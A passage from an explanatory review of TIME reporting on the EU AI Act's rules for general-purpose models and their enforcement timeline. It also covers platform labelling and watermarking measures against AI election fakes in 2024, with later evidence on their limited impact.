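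His report also describes the Commission's efforts to broker a compromise, which Serhan's profile of Breton leaves out. The Commission first proposed two tiers, with light duties for most foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. When some governments resisted, it offered on 19 November to reduce the stricter tier to a non-binding code of conduct. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, had already told TIME that weak rules of this kind were "an absolute no go".

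Parliament got more than Henshall's headline suggested it would. The final Act has two binding tiers of rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents. Codes of practice remain, mainly as a way for companies to show that they comply.

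The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2025 and let the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, so enforcement against the most powerful models is only months old in late 2026. Companies with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Fortune (2025) reported on a draft proposal to change the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in healthcare, policing and employment. It would give companies already deploying such systems a one-year grace period. The proposal did not concern the duties Henshall had written about, which have a separate timetable.

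### Labels, watermarks and the 2024 elections

Henshall's *Tech Companies Are Taking Action on AI Election Misinformation. Will It Matter?* (2023), published two weeks before his report on the AI Act, described two new measures against fakes in the coming year's elections. Meta would require labels on political advertisements digitally altered in a misleading way. Microsoft would offer tools for watermarking AI-generated content and a team to advise campaigns. PBS's *To help 2024 voters, Meta says it will begin labeling political ads* (2023) reported that Meta's rule would apply worldwide from 1 January 2024 and that users would see the label when they clicked on an advertisement.

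Most of the experts Henshall interviewed doubted that this would achieve much. Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, pointed out that anyone wanting to avoid a watermark could use a freely published model. Sacha Altay, of the University of Zurich, expected that people who set out to deceive would not disclose their use of AI. Henshall also cited the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that misleading content was already cheap to make, so better AI would add little to the problem.

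Elizabeth Seger, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was more worried that people would dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a problem that labels on advertisements do not address. In Gabon in 2019, an allegation that a video of the president was a deepfake helped to justify an attempted coup.

The best-known American case of 2024 fell outside both companies' measures. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary (Michigan Public, 2024). The call was not a Facebook advertisement, and it did not come from an official campaign that might have used Microsoft's watermark. Earlier, in September 2023, a fake recording circulated days before Slovakia's election. In it, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party appeared to discuss rigging the vote. The party unexpectedly lost, though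 nobody has established that the recording was the reason. Henshall's article, published about six weeks later, does not mention the recording.

Later evidence largely supported his experts' caution on the larger question. The Munich Security Conference concluded that, up to September 2024, AI-enabled disinformation had been less common and less effective than widely expected. Narayanan and Kapoor later reviewed 78 cases of political AI use and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. A raw count of AI incidents therefore overstates the amount of deception, and it can't show how many votes changed. Mia Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told TIME that this was hard to determine because the big platforms had restricted the data they shared. The evidence of a small effect therefore partly reflects missing data. CSET's *AI’s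 Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections* summarises her comments.

The findings may also become outdated quickly. Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI and misinformation for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, said AI played a limited role in 2024 partly because most fakes did not look real enough. CNS Maryland's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) reports her view alongside a newer case, in which Republican congressman Mike Collins's US Senate campaign produced an AI-generated fake. Altay had told Henshall that misinformation depended mostly on how far politicians would go to win votes, and that he saw no quick fix.
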